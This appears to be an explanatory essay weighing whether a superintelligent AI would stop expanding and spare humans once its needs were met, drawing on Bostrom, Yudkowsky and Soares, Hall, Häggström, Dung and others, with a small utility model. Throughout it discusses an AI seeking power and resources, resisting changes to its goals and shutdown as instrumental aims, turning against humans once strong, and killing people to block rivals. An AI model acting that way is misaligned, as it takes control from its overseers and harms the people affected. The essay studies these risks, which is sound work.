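# Whether an Advanced AI Would Restrain Itself Once It Had Enough

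## The question and the concepts behind it

A superintelligence is an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Since at least the early 2000s, researchers have argued about how one would behave, especially how it would treat everyone else once it had the power to take whatever it wanted. One hopeful answer is that it would first secure what it needs, which is electricity, computers and safety from anyone who might switch it off. On this view, it would then need nothing more and have no reason to rob or harm anyone. It would give up very little by treating others decently, and it would leave the rest of the world alone.

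Versions of this hope are common. The physicist Frank Tipler saw no reason for violence in *AI's Will Save Us All* (2015), because humans can live only in a thin shell of air around one small planet, while AIs can live anywhere. Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects the idea in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, but he reports that effective accelerationists, who want faster AI development, often claim that a superintelligence would not bother with Earth because the solar system is so large.

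The hopeful answer contains four separate claims, and each could be false while the others are true:

1. The AI has needs that a finite amount of resources can meet.
2. Once it has met them, it has no reason to take more.
3. It has some reason to treat others well.
4. That reason survives as the AI grows further in ability and power.

The claims about needs are relevant to whether the AI would stop expanding (taking control of more matter, energy, computing power or territory), and those about treating others well to whether it would spare humans.

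People who have met their basic needs go on acquiring things for comfort, for status or to help others, so meeting a need does not by itself remove the reason to take more. Similarly, an AI could treat others well without counting humans among them. The economist Scott Sumner has argued that agents become more ethical as they become more intelligent. A reply to him, *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?*, puts the chance above 90 percent that the future will belong to entities that cooperate under an ethical system at least as advanced as the human one, but expresses much less confidence that humans will be among those they cooperate with. And an AI that behaves well only because it is too weak to do otherwise will lose that reason once it is strong enough.

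### Goals and the means to them

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps achieve a final goal. For someone who works to support a family, the family's welfare is a final goal and wages are an instrumental one. An AI wants something, in this sense, if it reliably steers towards it, whether or not it has feelings.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) used this distinction in *The Superintelligent Will* to state two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A good planner can plan for any goal, so how well it plans is weak evidence of what its goal is.

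Bostrom qualifies his thesis in several ways. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. A more serious difficulty comes from philosophers who think that anyone who fully grasps a moral truth is thereby moved to act on it. David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire supports the thesis, but Bostrom does not need to rely on Hume or refute these philosophers. An AI might be superb at choosing means and still lack whatever faculty moral understanding requires, or it might have other desires strong enough to override what it understood. Bostrom borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain that will fall on a future Tuesday. Such a man may be irrational but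 could still be an excellent planner.

The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, but people will not pick one of them at random. Bostrom allows that designers might succeed in giving an AI the goal they intended, and that an AI copied from a human brain might inherit human motives. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel goes much further in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*. He grants that in theory a brilliant mind could have stupid values, but argues that in practice certain kinds of mind tend to develop certain kinds of values, and that developers will start their systems off with some version of human ones. His argument is about which minds are likely, so it does not refute the thesis. If the thesis is right, intelligence alone does not guarantee good values, and an optimist has to explain what else would give a superintelligence a reason to treat others well.

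Bostrom's other thesis is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, of which he lists five. An agent has a reason to survive, because it can then keep working towards its goal. It has a reason to keep its final goals from being changed, because a later version of itself with different goals would work for those instead. Better reasoning and better technology help with most projects. More resources do too, because an agent with mature technology could turn matter and energy to almost any use.

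None of this requires greed or an instinct for survival. In *Humans evolved to be selfish, aggressive, and greedy*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe an AI that steers a robot across a street to fetch coffee. The AI keeps the robot away from trucks because the robot couldn't fetch the coffee if it were crushed.

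The best-known illustration of both theses is the paperclip maximiser. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It resists any attempt to change that goal, and it turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom chose a silly goal to show that great intelligence need not improve an AI's goals, and did not offer the example as a forecast. The AI threatens humans because they live on material it can use, not because it bears them malice.

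Researchers disagree about how much the usefulness of resources and power tells us about what agents will actually do. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, observes that money would serve many of a person's goals without making that person a bank robber. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the instrumental convergence thesis and thinks it predicts most about agents within reach of near-absolute power.

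### What "material needs" could mean for an AI

Hunger is limited because a body can use only so much food. The need for oxygen is an even clearer case. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, another page of their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, yet hardly anyone on land keeps a growing stockpile of oxygen canisters. Whether an AI's needs are limited in the same way, as the hopeful answer assumes, depends on which needs one has in mind.

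The most modest candidate for "enough" is the hardware and energy needed to keep the AI running. This amount is fixed only if the AI is content with a fixed speed and lifespan, since extra computing power would let it think faster and last longer. Bostrom calls it "entirely unwarranted" to suggest that a superintelligence without competitors would want only enough computing power for its own mind and perhaps some virtual reality.

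Security is harder to cap, because an AI can always make another backup or add another ring of defences, and the danger it guards against may be remote. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of an AI that wants to protect something until the end of time, and so prepares for aliens who might turn up millions of years from now. A person with the same worry would soon run out of money and patience, but a superintelligence might not.

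A paperclip maximiser can also use resources as direct inputs to its goal, limited only by the available matter. Bostrom argues that even an AI that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep using resources after making them, to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but none brings it to 100 percent. The problem grows when an AI has several goals, since one that can never be fully satisfied is enough to keep the agent acquiring resources.

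All of these examples depend on comparing the value of a few more resources with the effort of acquiring them. Marginal utility is how much an agent gains, by its own values, from one more unit of resources, and for the 32-paperclip AI it falls steeply. But Bostrom expects the effort to fall as well. A von Neumann probe is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from the material it finds. An AI that launched a single successful one could, with a one-off effort, gradually colonise a large part of the observable universe, provided nobody else was already there. Even an AI that cared only about its home planet could use distant matter to build computers that work out better ways of arranging the planet, and defences to protect it.

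Impatience would not obviously stop an agent from sending probes to gather resources. An agent that cares little about the far future cares little about the resources a probe would gather a hundred million years from now, but Bostrom notes that it cares equally little about the resources used to launch the probe then. However, because the gains come some time after launch, an agent too impatient to value anything that takes decades to arrive might never send a probe.

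The argument has other limits, several of which Bostrom states. An AI without cheap spaceflight may find that expansion is not worth the resources. One that arrives late may find that rivals have taken everything within reach, and one that is unsure whether it has rivals faces strategic questions that, he concedes, nobody yet understands well. The 32-paperclip AI keeps checking only as long as it has nothing better to do and always takes the action with the highest expected value, so an AI that settled for a good enough result might stop.

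Even so, the argument reveals a problem with the hopeful answer, which relies on abundance to make decency easy. An AI with vast resources would give up almost nothing by leaving one planet alone, but those resources would also make it easy to expand into the next star system. Having them doesn't determine whether the AI will be kind, keep expanding, or do both.

### Why an AI might hold back

Suppose an AI could mine a valley where people live, and does not. There are at least three possible explanations.

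An AI that leaves the ore under an inhabited valley in the ground may be showing moral restraint, which means holding back because it cares about others or accepts a moral rule. It wants the ore, or could use it, but leaves it for the sake of the people above it. Or it may be showing instrumental restraint, which means holding back because taking the valley might set back its own goals, since the inhabitants would fight or other AIs would stop trading with a thief. A third possibility is that its wants are satisfied and it has no use for more ore, in which case its reasons need not involve the people in the valley.

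To the valley's inhabitants, these kinds of restraint look alike until circumstances change. Instrumental restraint lasts only as long as it serves the AI's goal, which is why Bostrom warns against relying on it. An AI that cooperates for this reason would take "a sinister turn" as soon as destroying humanity served its goal better. Satisfied wants protect the valley until the AI acquires a new want or comes to see the inhabitants as a threat to what it already has. Moral restraint does not depend on the inhabitants being strong or the ore being useless, so people in a weak position would most want an AI to have this kind. It does depend on the AI having the right values in the first place and keeping them. Goal protection, as Bostrom describes it, would help the AI keep them, because an AI that really cares about people has a reason to resist becoming one that does not.

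### Constraints on action and goals

Moral restraint can take two forms that are easy to confuse. It can be a constraint on what the agent itself may do, such as "do not kill," or a goal of bringing about some state of the world, such as "keep humans alive."

Constraints of this sort are central to the philosopher Robert Nozick's political theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, he held that a person may not kill an innocent person even when that is the only way to stop a murderer from killing three others. Someone trying to minimise murders would kill the one to save the three, but Nozick's rule restricts the agent's own conduct and does not require the agent to reduce killing in general.

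AI developers already use the distinction. Anthropic's published description of how it wants its Claude models to behave includes a short list of absolute prohibitions. One forbids serious help to anyone trying to build weapons capable of mass casualties. Anthropic specifies that these prohibitions restrict Claude's own actions and "are not broader goals that Claude should otherwise promote". For example, Claude must never assist a biological attack, but the rule does not require it to do whatever would prevent one. Anthropic accepts that this gives unattractive results in some cases because it prefers the predictability.

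The difference between a prohibition and a goal matters a great deal for expansion. An AI can always comply with a list of prohibitions by doing nothing, so the list gives it no reason to acquire resources. A goal can give it a very strong reason, even when the goal is benevolent. An AI whose only final goal was to keep humans alive would be in much the same position as Bostrom's AI that cares only about its home planet, because more matter would always make the people it protects a little safer. It could therefore expand without limit, and it might also decide that people were safest in confinement.

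A prohibition on killing has the opposite weakness, because it gives the AI no reason to rescue anyone and does not by itself limit how much the AI takes, as long as nobody dies as a result. Limiting that would require a separate rule about acquisition. Anthropic's document contains a version of this rule, under which Claude should avoid gathering resources, influence or capabilities beyond what its current task requires. Such a rule could restrain even an AI whose wants had no limit.

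### Sparing humans and ceasing to grow

An AI could spare humans and still never stop expanding. Tipler predicts that AIs will leave Earth for good and spread through the universe. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber expects something similar. In a conference address covered in TelecomTV's *Moonshot*, he noted that Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light and predicted that AIs would go where most of the resources are, expanding in ways that humans cannot follow. If such an AI also obeyed a strict rule against harming people, it could leave Earth its sunlight and turn every other planet it could reach into machinery. Humans would survive but have no prospect of settling anywhere else.

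An AI with limited wants could also harm humans before it stops expanding. Suppose it wants only the energy and matter of a few solar systems. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that it would still start on Earth, where the simplest course is to dig up the nearest material, and that this could leave the planet uninhabitable. The AI might also kill people deliberately, to stop them from building a rival superintelligence that would compete for the same systems.

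## The argument that agents become moral when they can afford it

The hope that a superintelligence would behave decently owes much of its appeal to history. Over the centuries people have become more knowledgeable and much richer, and by modern standards they treat one another better. Someone who thinks knowledge or wealth caused the improvement can expect an AI with far more of both to behave better still.

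### The case from intelligence

Sumner made his claim about intelligence and ethics in 2025, in a conversation with Nate Soares at LessOnline, a gathering of bloggers. He was cautiously optimistic that the pattern would continue beyond the human level. He went further in Doom Debates' *Will AI Have a Moral Compass?* (2025), a podcast debate from the same event. He had sounded more worried in 2017, when he wrote on Econlib that experts' sharp disagreement was a reason to take the threat from AI seriously. At the time, he mainly feared that a human fanatic would use AI to get rid of mankind.

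The Bayesian Investor blogger, who wrote *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?*, described Sumner's fuller argument in a follow-up post. Sumner follows the philosopher Richard Rorty, who held that morality can be true only in a weak sense that depends on a society and its history. He does not rely on moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Sumner also thinks that an unaligned AI, one that does not share its makers' values, would probably be more ethical than an aligned one. He argues that if Nazis had built an AI and failed to give it their values, it would have had more empathy for Jews than an AI that shared them. The blogger finds this partly right, but suspects that it applies only where a moral system contains contradictions that a more intelligent mind could notice. An AI that started from a consistent version of Nazi morality might find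 nothing in it to correct.

Dung (2024), in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, gives a more general reason to connect intelligence with morality. Other things being equal, a smarter person should reason better and know more, including about morality. Dung cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few of the twentieth century's great scientists and intellectuals supported Nazi Germany. The physicist Werner Heisenberg is perhaps the most striking exception.

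People readily make the same inference about machines. Across nine preregistered studies with 3,895 participants in total, *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* reports that people infer both moral competence and moral motivation from an AI's intelligence. The inference could be correct, but the fact that people make it readily is not evidence that it is.

Competence and motivation are different, and the examples mostly concern people, who usually have some of each. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom accepted that a superintelligence could easily surpass humans in moral thinking, to the extent that ethics is a matter of thinking, but he expected its designers to determine what it originally wanted. Psychopaths may show that competence and motivation can be separate in humans too. Sumner's position implies that psychopaths cannot feel empathy, because their cognition lacks something. Bayesian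 Investor asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, which answered that they can empathise but usually don't unless it serves their goals or someone prompts them. That is weak evidence, but if it is right, even a human can understand other people's feelings and not care about them.

### Hall's virtuous machines

The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall makes a much longer case in *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of his book *Beyond AI*. Forty thousand years ago, he writes, people lived in tribes of a few hundred and were more or less constantly at war. Their descendants live virtually at peace in societies that span a continent. Human genes have barely changed since, so Hall attributes the improvement to ideas and concludes that "the reason we have gotten better is mostly because we have gotten smarter." He argues that lying and stealing benefit an agent only in the very short term, and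 that a smarter agent is more likely to understand this.

An AI would have several advantages in learning that lesson. It could inherit the memories of other AIs. Without a fixed lifespan, it could not count on dying before anyone discovered its crimes. It could keep track of a huge number of other agents and deal only with the honest ones. Designers could also leave out the human instincts for dominance and revenge, so that AIs start out nice and learn selfishness only if their circumstances demand it. This last advantage would come from the designers' choices, not from the AI's intelligence.

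Hall describes something closer to honest dealing than to kindness. He considers which traits an AI would keep as it repeatedly improved itself, and suggests knowledge of economics and game theory, intelligence, trustworthiness, a lack of violent emotions, and enlightened self-interest, but does not list care for others. An AI with these traits would keep its bargains with anyone whose cooperation it needed, which is instrumental restraint, but Hall concedes that it might not need everyone's. AIs could differ in ability far more than people do, and he allows that such gaps could remove the evolutionary pressure to return favours. He also expects companies and armies to build plenty of AIs that are selfish or worse.

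Hall's answer to gaps in ability is comparative advantage, the economic principle that trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything. In his example, a fast worker can make eight widgets an hour or four of the more complicated doohickeys, while a neighbour, Joe, can make only one of either. After an eight-hour day, the fast worker swaps twelve widgets for Joe's eight doohickeys. Without the trade, the fast worker would have had to work another half an hour to end up with the same goods, and Joe another four hours. Hall concludes that AIs will gain from trading with humans however productive the AIs become. But his example compares trading only with working alone, and leaves out the option of the fast worker taking over Joe's workshop.

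Hall expects even virtuous machines to keep growing. He thinks that in the long run few AIs will lack a basic motivation to reproduce, because those that make more of themselves will become more common.

If people's brains have stayed the same for forty thousand years, his history is also poor evidence about the effect of a more capable brain, because the improvement came from accumulated knowledge and institutions. Goertzel's comparison between species is more relevant. Mammals are more intelligent than reptiles or earthworms and tend to show more compassion. Humans, he argues, extend their compassion more widely than most other mammals because greater intelligence lets them empathise with creatures unlike themselves.

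Species differ in more than intelligence, though. Mammals nurse their young and many live in groups, so compassion is useful to them in a way it may not be to an earthworm. A reader who commented on *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?* raised a similar objection about AI. Humans evolved as social animals that both compete and cooperate, they know that other animals have a similar history, and they raise their children on stories about animals with human personalities. An AI would probably have no such kinship with humans, so the reader concluded that the trend should not reassure us at all.

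Goertzel relies on design as well as intelligence to produce good behaviour. He says his team is designing its system for self-understanding and moral agency, because he thinks this makes good outcomes more likely than building a system to pursue narrow rewards. He adds that nothing can guarantee good outcomes.

### The case from wealth

Much of the evidence that intelligence makes agents moral could equally be evidence that wealth does. Hall notes that crime has a strong negative correlation with IQ, but also that almost all career criminals are poor, so the correlation alone cannot show whether intelligence or wealth matters.

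He then compares the wealth of nations using World Bank figures from 2006. Total wealth per person was $7,532 in low-income countries, about a quarter of it in natural resources such as farmland. In high-income countries it was $439,063, with only 2 percent in natural resources and about 80 percent in intangible wealth, which includes people's skills and the value of institutions such as the rule of law. A thief cannot take a country's skills or institutions, so robbery gains little where wealth takes this form and may destroy a lot.

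Hall's explanation is that honesty makes countries rich. The hope that a well-supplied AI would restrain itself depends on the reverse, that riches make agents honest, and comparing rich and poor countries cannot show which causes which. The figures may also be a poor guide to an AI's situation. If it wants matter and energy, most of what it values will be in planets and stars, which it can simply take.

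Hall comes closer to an argument from plenty when he discusses the pecking order. He thinks evolution gave humans powerful feelings about rank because sharing food equally in a famine could have killed everyone. These feelings let those at the top survive while those at the bottom died without a fight. They also make people obey leaders who order atrocities. Modern technology produces enough to remove the original reason for these feelings, but Hall says they have outlasted the scarcity, so plenty has not been enough to rid humans of them. He hopes AIs will never have them.

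Kornetzke (2026), in *Morning Musings on AI Superintelligence*, makes an argument from plenty that does not depend on the AI being good. He assumes that a superintelligence has escaped control, has goals that conflict with ours and regards humans as a threat, but still sees no reason it would have to exterminate them. It could negotiate with humans, deter them, make itself indispensable or, like Tipler's AIs, leave Earth for the greater resources of space. These alternatives would take few of the AI's resources. Its choice would depend on whether it cares about using even slightly fewer resources, and on whether it values human lives at all.

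### Whom a moral AI would include

Even if AIs became steadily more ethical, humans might not benefit, so *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?* treats the rise of cooperative agents and the inclusion of humans as separate claims. The blogger is more confident about cooperation because economists can track its benefits with fairly objective figures such as GDP and life expectancy. The evidence that humans would be included is the growth of the moral circle, the set of beings whose interests people take into account. But people judge that growth by their present moral standards, so it would look like progress to them even if each generation were only following a fashion.

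The blogger adds that being inside the circle is not always pleasant. In recent decades, children have lost much of their freedom to wander, almost like zoo animals whose keepers put safety ahead of happiness. The blogger can easily imagine AIs treating humans the same way.

Animals are our nearest test of how the powerful treat those with much less intelligence, and the blogger uses them to try to separate the effects of intelligence and wealth. Most people already know the moral objections to factory farming, yet cost seems to influence how they treat chickens much more than any new moral insight does. The blogger's impression is that growing intelligence has not made people treat animals more ethically, while growing wealth has done so weakly. The follow-up on Bayesian Investor offers an explanation. People sometimes mistreat animals because they need cheap resources to help their children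 prosper, and that pressure eases as they get richer.

People also protect animals to show other people that they are cooperative, and the follow-up argues that this has become more important as more people deal with strangers. Kindness to a dog is a better signal than kindness to an octopus, partly because dogs can show gratitude and partly because other people are more likely to notice. The blogger sees no obvious reason why superintelligences would send one another such signals. Humans might also be further from a superintelligence than chickens are from humans. Another comment on the original post suggested ants or rotifers, which are microscopic animals, as a closer comparison.

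The blogger thinks that whether humans stay in the circle depends on things that are hard to predict, such as how much effort it takes an AI to deal with them and whether the AI has altruistic goals.

### The price of decency

A small model shows how cost, wealth and altruism fit together. Suppose that an agent has resources R and can spare some others at a cost of C, measured in the same units. Its utility function u gives the value of any amount of resources for its other goals, and v is how much it values sparing the others, on the same scale as u. It spares them if

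v > u(R) − u(R − C)

The right-hand side is how much worse the agent does at its other goals when it has C less. Sumner and Goertzel in effect expect intelligence to raise v. Kornetzke's alternatives that use few resources would lower C, as would Hall's gains from trade. If other agents' cooperation is worth more than their resources, C falls below zero, and even an agent that cares nothing for them will leave them alone. Wealth raises R, and how that changes the right-hand side depends on the shape of u. The table gives the right-hand side for three kinds of agent when C is 1.

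| How the agent values resources | Price when R is 10 | Price when R is 2.2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic: each doubling adds the same amount | 0.105 | 0.00000000045 |
| Linear: each unit adds the same amount | 1 | 1 |
| Sated: nothing beyond 5 units adds anything | 0 | 0 |

A logarithmic agent with resources R loses ln(R) − ln(R − C) in utility when it gives up C. This loss is close to C/R when C is small compared with R, so it falls by about half each time the agent doubles its wealth. The figure of 2.2 billion corresponds to an AI that controls the Sun's entire output, because about one part in 2.2 billion of that light reaches Earth. Such an AI would lose less than a billionth of a unit of utility by leaving Earth its sunlight, so a very faint concern for humans would be enough for it to do so.

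Rearranging the condition gives the wealth a logarithmic agent needs before it behaves well: R must be greater than C/(1 − e^(−v)), or roughly C/v when v is small. If v is 0.01 and C is 1, the agent takes what it wants until it has about 100 units, then spares the others, even though it cares about them exactly as much as before. This matches the blogger's impression that people treat chickens a little better as they get richer, without having learned anything new about right and wrong.

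The same formula gives a discouraging result for an agent that is not yet rich. If sparing others means giving up 90 percent of the agent's available resources, the loss in utility is 2.3, and it rises without limit as C approaches R. A young superintelligence limited to Earth's resources could be in this position. Its later wealth would help humans only if they survived until then, or if the AI took that wealth into account from the start.

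C may include more than the value of the land and sunlight that humans use. Suppose the Sun-owning AI spares humans, and there is a one-in-a-million chance that they later ruin it, leaving it with a single unit of resources. The expected loss is a millionth of ln(2.2 billion), or about 0.00002, which is roughly 47,000 times the loss from giving up the sunlight. It also increases with wealth, because a richer agent has more to lose.

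Sparing Earth means giving up a fixed amount of resources, which matters less as the agent grows. But an agent with logarithmic utility that passes up a chance to double its resources loses ln(2), or about 0.69, in utility whether it starts with 10 units or 2.2 billion. For the AI that owns the Sun's output, this is about 1.5 billion times the utility it would lose by leaving Earth its light. Greater wealth can therefore make sparing humans a negligible loss while leaving the agent as much reason as ever to double its resources again, provided that there is something left to take and taking it does not become too much harder.

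Getting richer does not make a linear agent more likely to restrain itself. Earth's metal would make as many paperclips for a paperclip maximiser that already owned a galaxy as for one that owned nothing else. However small a fraction of its holdings Earth was, the maximiser would spare it only if v were greater than the full value of those paperclips. Many agents might fall between the linear and logarithmic cases. If an AI has one goal with diminishing returns and another that is linear, the value it loses by sparing Earth falls at first as it gets richer, then levels off at the value of what it could have achieved for the linear goal with Earth's resources. That loss approaches zero only if marginal utility does too.

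A sated agent loses nothing by giving up C, as long as it would still have enough afterward. Any concern for others (v) above zero is then enough to make it act morally, so the hopeful answer works best here. Bostrom's AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips comes close to being sated, but it would still benefit slightly from using more resources to check its count, and its concern for others would have to outweigh that benefit.

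If v is zero, wealth gives an agent no motive to spare anyone. An agent with logarithmic utility places an extremely small value on Earth's sunlight once it is rich, but the value never reaches zero, so it takes the sunlight even when it hardly needs it. A sated agent has no use for the sunlight but also no objection to blocking it, and might do so for a reason as trivial as a more convenient place to park its machinery. Wealth also makes it easier to act on bad wishes as well as good ones, so a richer AI could more easily harm humans because it disliked them or was curious about how they behave under torture.

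Wealth, then, makes decency a smaller sacrifice only for agents with diminishing returns, and it cannot make an agent care about others. Researchers disagree about whether an AI would have even slight kindness towards humans. The blogger Bayesian Investor thinks uncertainty about moral trends should bring a sensible person's estimate of the chance of doom below 90 percent, but that getting it to 50 percent or lower requires analysing which goals training is likely to give AIs.

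## The argument that a superintelligence would find out what is right and do it

More wealth will not give an AI concern for others if it starts with none, but some philosophers think more understanding would. The idea is old. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* recounts that Socrates argued nobody knowingly does wrong and that Kant grounded moral agency in reason. More recently, *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral realism is true, a future AI that is a genuine moral agent will live by objective moral values whether or not its designers want it to.

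An AI that found out what is right and did it would show moral restraint without anyone having to build it in. It is hard, however, to show that intelligence leads to good conduct. Philosophers have tried by appealing to the ability to question one's goals, the way minds learn, and the nature of moral truth.

### Questioning one's own goals

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, look for a flaw in the standard argument that superintelligent AI threatens humanity. Its first premise is that such an AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control. Its second, the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. To escape human control, a machine would need general intelligence, the kind humans have but more of it. The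 orthogonality thesis holds for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal. But general intelligence includes the ability to ask whether a goal is worth having. A person brought up to care only about paperclips could reflect on that goal and give it up, so a superintelligence should be able to do the same.

Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary program that is superhumanly good at Go. People who fear AI suppose that the program could work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet they also suppose that it would never conclude that some things matter more than winning at Go. If the program can reason about banks and power supplies, Müller and Cannon see no principled reason why it could not reason about ethics too. They do not think a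 program that can reason only about Go could take over the world, though it might still do serious damage if people designed or used it badly.

The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that a superintelligent Go program could consider whether killing everyone is bad but would not necessarily conclude that it is. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to believe false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. But if "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the claim that killing all humans is bad is also false when the number of wins stays the same. The program would reach the conclusion we want only if it used some other standard of badness, and it would act on that conclusion only if it cared about that standard.

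The same problem arises when an AI reconsiders its final goal. A paperclip maximiser that wondered whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal would still judge both goals by how many paperclips each would yield. It would therefore usually protect the goal it has, as Bostrom predicted.

In some exceptional cases, a paperclip maximiser would change its own goal. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful AI threatens to smash the maximiser and destroy every paperclip it finds, but offers to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if the maximiser adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal instead. The maximiser rewrites its goal at once, but it does so for the sake of paperclips, and a threat from an AI with worse values would have worked just as well.

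Dung argues that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from final goals but not from moral reasoning. A superintelligence could write the best ethics papers in the world and have no wish to act on their conclusions.

Müller and Cannon's best evidence is that people sometimes rethink their deepest goals and then live differently. Dung suggests that the human equivalents of an AI's final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody gives up through reasoning. This seems unconvincing, since hunger strikers override one of those drives for the sake of something they care about more. Dung's better answer is that training may fix an AI's goals by a process that has little to do with its reasoning, which may not be true of people. Häggström adds that people may be flexible because they don't know what they ultimately want, and so try out one aim after another.

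These replies work best for an AI with a definite goal to protect. Häggström admits that his defence is slightly circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible, which is part of the dispute. An AI with values as muddled as a person's might well reason its way to new ones. Whether the new values would be better depends on the values it started with and what it counted as an improvement.

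### Learning about people and learning about right and wrong

Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, starts from how children learn. To predict much of its world, an infant has to work out what the people in it want and believe, and to learn from them it has to trust them a little before it has proof that they deserve it. In their second year, children will help a stranger finish a task that has gone wrong, without being promised a reward. By three or four, they object to rules from adults in authority if they think the rules are harmful or unfair. Two-year-old humans and chimpanzees are about equally good at solving problems alone, but only the humans readily take on roles in a joint task and share the proceeds. Railton thinks this readiness to cooperate allowed human knowledge to grow far beyond that of chimpanzees.

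He suspects that the ability to respond properly to harm and unfairness has the same root as the ability to learn in general. If so, moral sensitivity could be a deep feature of any highly intelligent system, and removing it would damage the rest of the system. He points to evidence that psychopaths have serious deficits in attention, impulse control and foreseeing bad outcomes, including for themselves. He grants that manipulative people without these deficits can do well for a long time, but argues that they live off a community of trust that people like them could not have built.

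Railton also polls his students at the University of Michigan about imaginary accidents. In one, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless you beckon to a large man, who will step onto the track and stop it with his body. Typically 60 to 70 percent say you should not beckon. In a second, you can wave the five workers off the track, but another man will see the gesture, step onto the track and die. Here 70 to 90 percent say you should wave. Each gesture kills one person and saves five. Most students would trust a roommate less for having beckoned, but not for having waved. Railton infers that moral intuitions draw on a general understanding of people, including what sort of person would do such a thing. He calls these informal polls only suggestive.

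But a swindler also needs a general understanding of people. Railton's evidence makes it plausible that an AI good at dealing with humans would know what hurts them and what they consider unfair, and Dung accepts that this knowledge may come with intelligence. Railton's evidence is weaker support for the claim that the AI would mind hurting them. The evidence about psychopaths does connect conduct with ability, but only in humans, whose brains may happen to use the same mechanisms for both.

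Railton closes with the hope that superintelligent machines should be able to see that humans are worth more as partners than as "peons or fodder", especially if the machines develop by learning alongside people. This hope does not depend on the machines being moral, and he does not claim that they must be. An AI that spared humans because it needed partners would show only instrumental restraint.

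### Moral truth and the motive to follow it

The most rigorous case for a moral superintelligence is in Häggström's *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2018), although he doubts that the argument's premises are true. One possible weakness of the framework, which combines the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses, is that it would fail if three philosophical views were all true: moral realism; the view that a sufficiently intelligent agent can discover the moral truths; and motivational internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act right is thereby moved to do it. In a later paper, Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". If all three views hold, and the moral motive is strong enough to outweigh its other motives, a superintelligent paperclip maximiser would discover that killing everyone is wrong and give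 up its plan.

Moral realism alone does not ensure that a superintelligence would do what is right. Suppose the true morality is the Ten Commandments. A Go program could work out that killing all humans would repeatedly break the commandment against killing, and still pursue only the goal of winning at Go.

Dung cites figures from the 2020 PhilPapers survey, the largest survey of professional philosophers, to show that the premises are reasonably popular. Among metaethicists, who study the nature of morality, 65.35 percent accept or lean towards moral realism and 41.18 percent accept or lean towards internalism. Slightly more, 44.80 percent, favour externalism, the view that someone can judge an act right and feel no pull towards doing it.

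If realists and non-realists were equally likely to be internalists, multiplying the first two figures would give the share of metaethicists who hold both views, about 27 percent. But Dung thinks it clear that being a realist makes a philosopher more likely to be an externalist. If so, the true share is below 27 percent. From the two figures alone, the share could be anywhere from about 6.5 percent, if the groups overlapped as little as possible, to about 41 percent, if every internalist were also a realist.

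Even the correct share would only measure what proportion of philosophers hold both views, not the probability that both are true. The survey also did not ask whether people can know moral truths. Dung says that few philosophers defend the view that they can't. Evolutionary debunking arguments, however, give some reason to doubt that they can. These arguments start from the idea that natural selection favoured moral beliefs that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, whether or not the beliefs were true. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad argue that these arguments create problems for attempts to give AI the right values. If human moral beliefs are unreliable, an AI that learned its ethics from human writing could inherit the errors.

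Many internalists also hold a weaker view than the argument needs. They think a moral judgement motivates people only if they meet some condition, such as being psychologically normal or practically rational, and that other motives can still outweigh it. A superintelligence might not meet the condition, or it might have a stronger desire for something else, such as making paperclips.

Dung grants the strong version of internalism for the sake of argument and still finds that it gives no protection. The standard problem for internalists is the amoralist, who understands morality very well but is completely unmoved by it, such as a professor of ethics who gives excellent advice and has no inclination to follow it. Strong internalists don't usually deny that such people exist. They say that the professor isn't making a genuine moral judgement when calling an act wrong, perhaps because the professor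 is only reporting what other people call wrong. In the same way, a superintelligence could say that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. Strong internalism implies only that its statement was not a sincere moral judgement, which Dung observes "is not comforting."

Similarly, if someone defined a true friend as one who never betrays you, no true friend would ever betray you, but the definition would not make your friends any more loyal.

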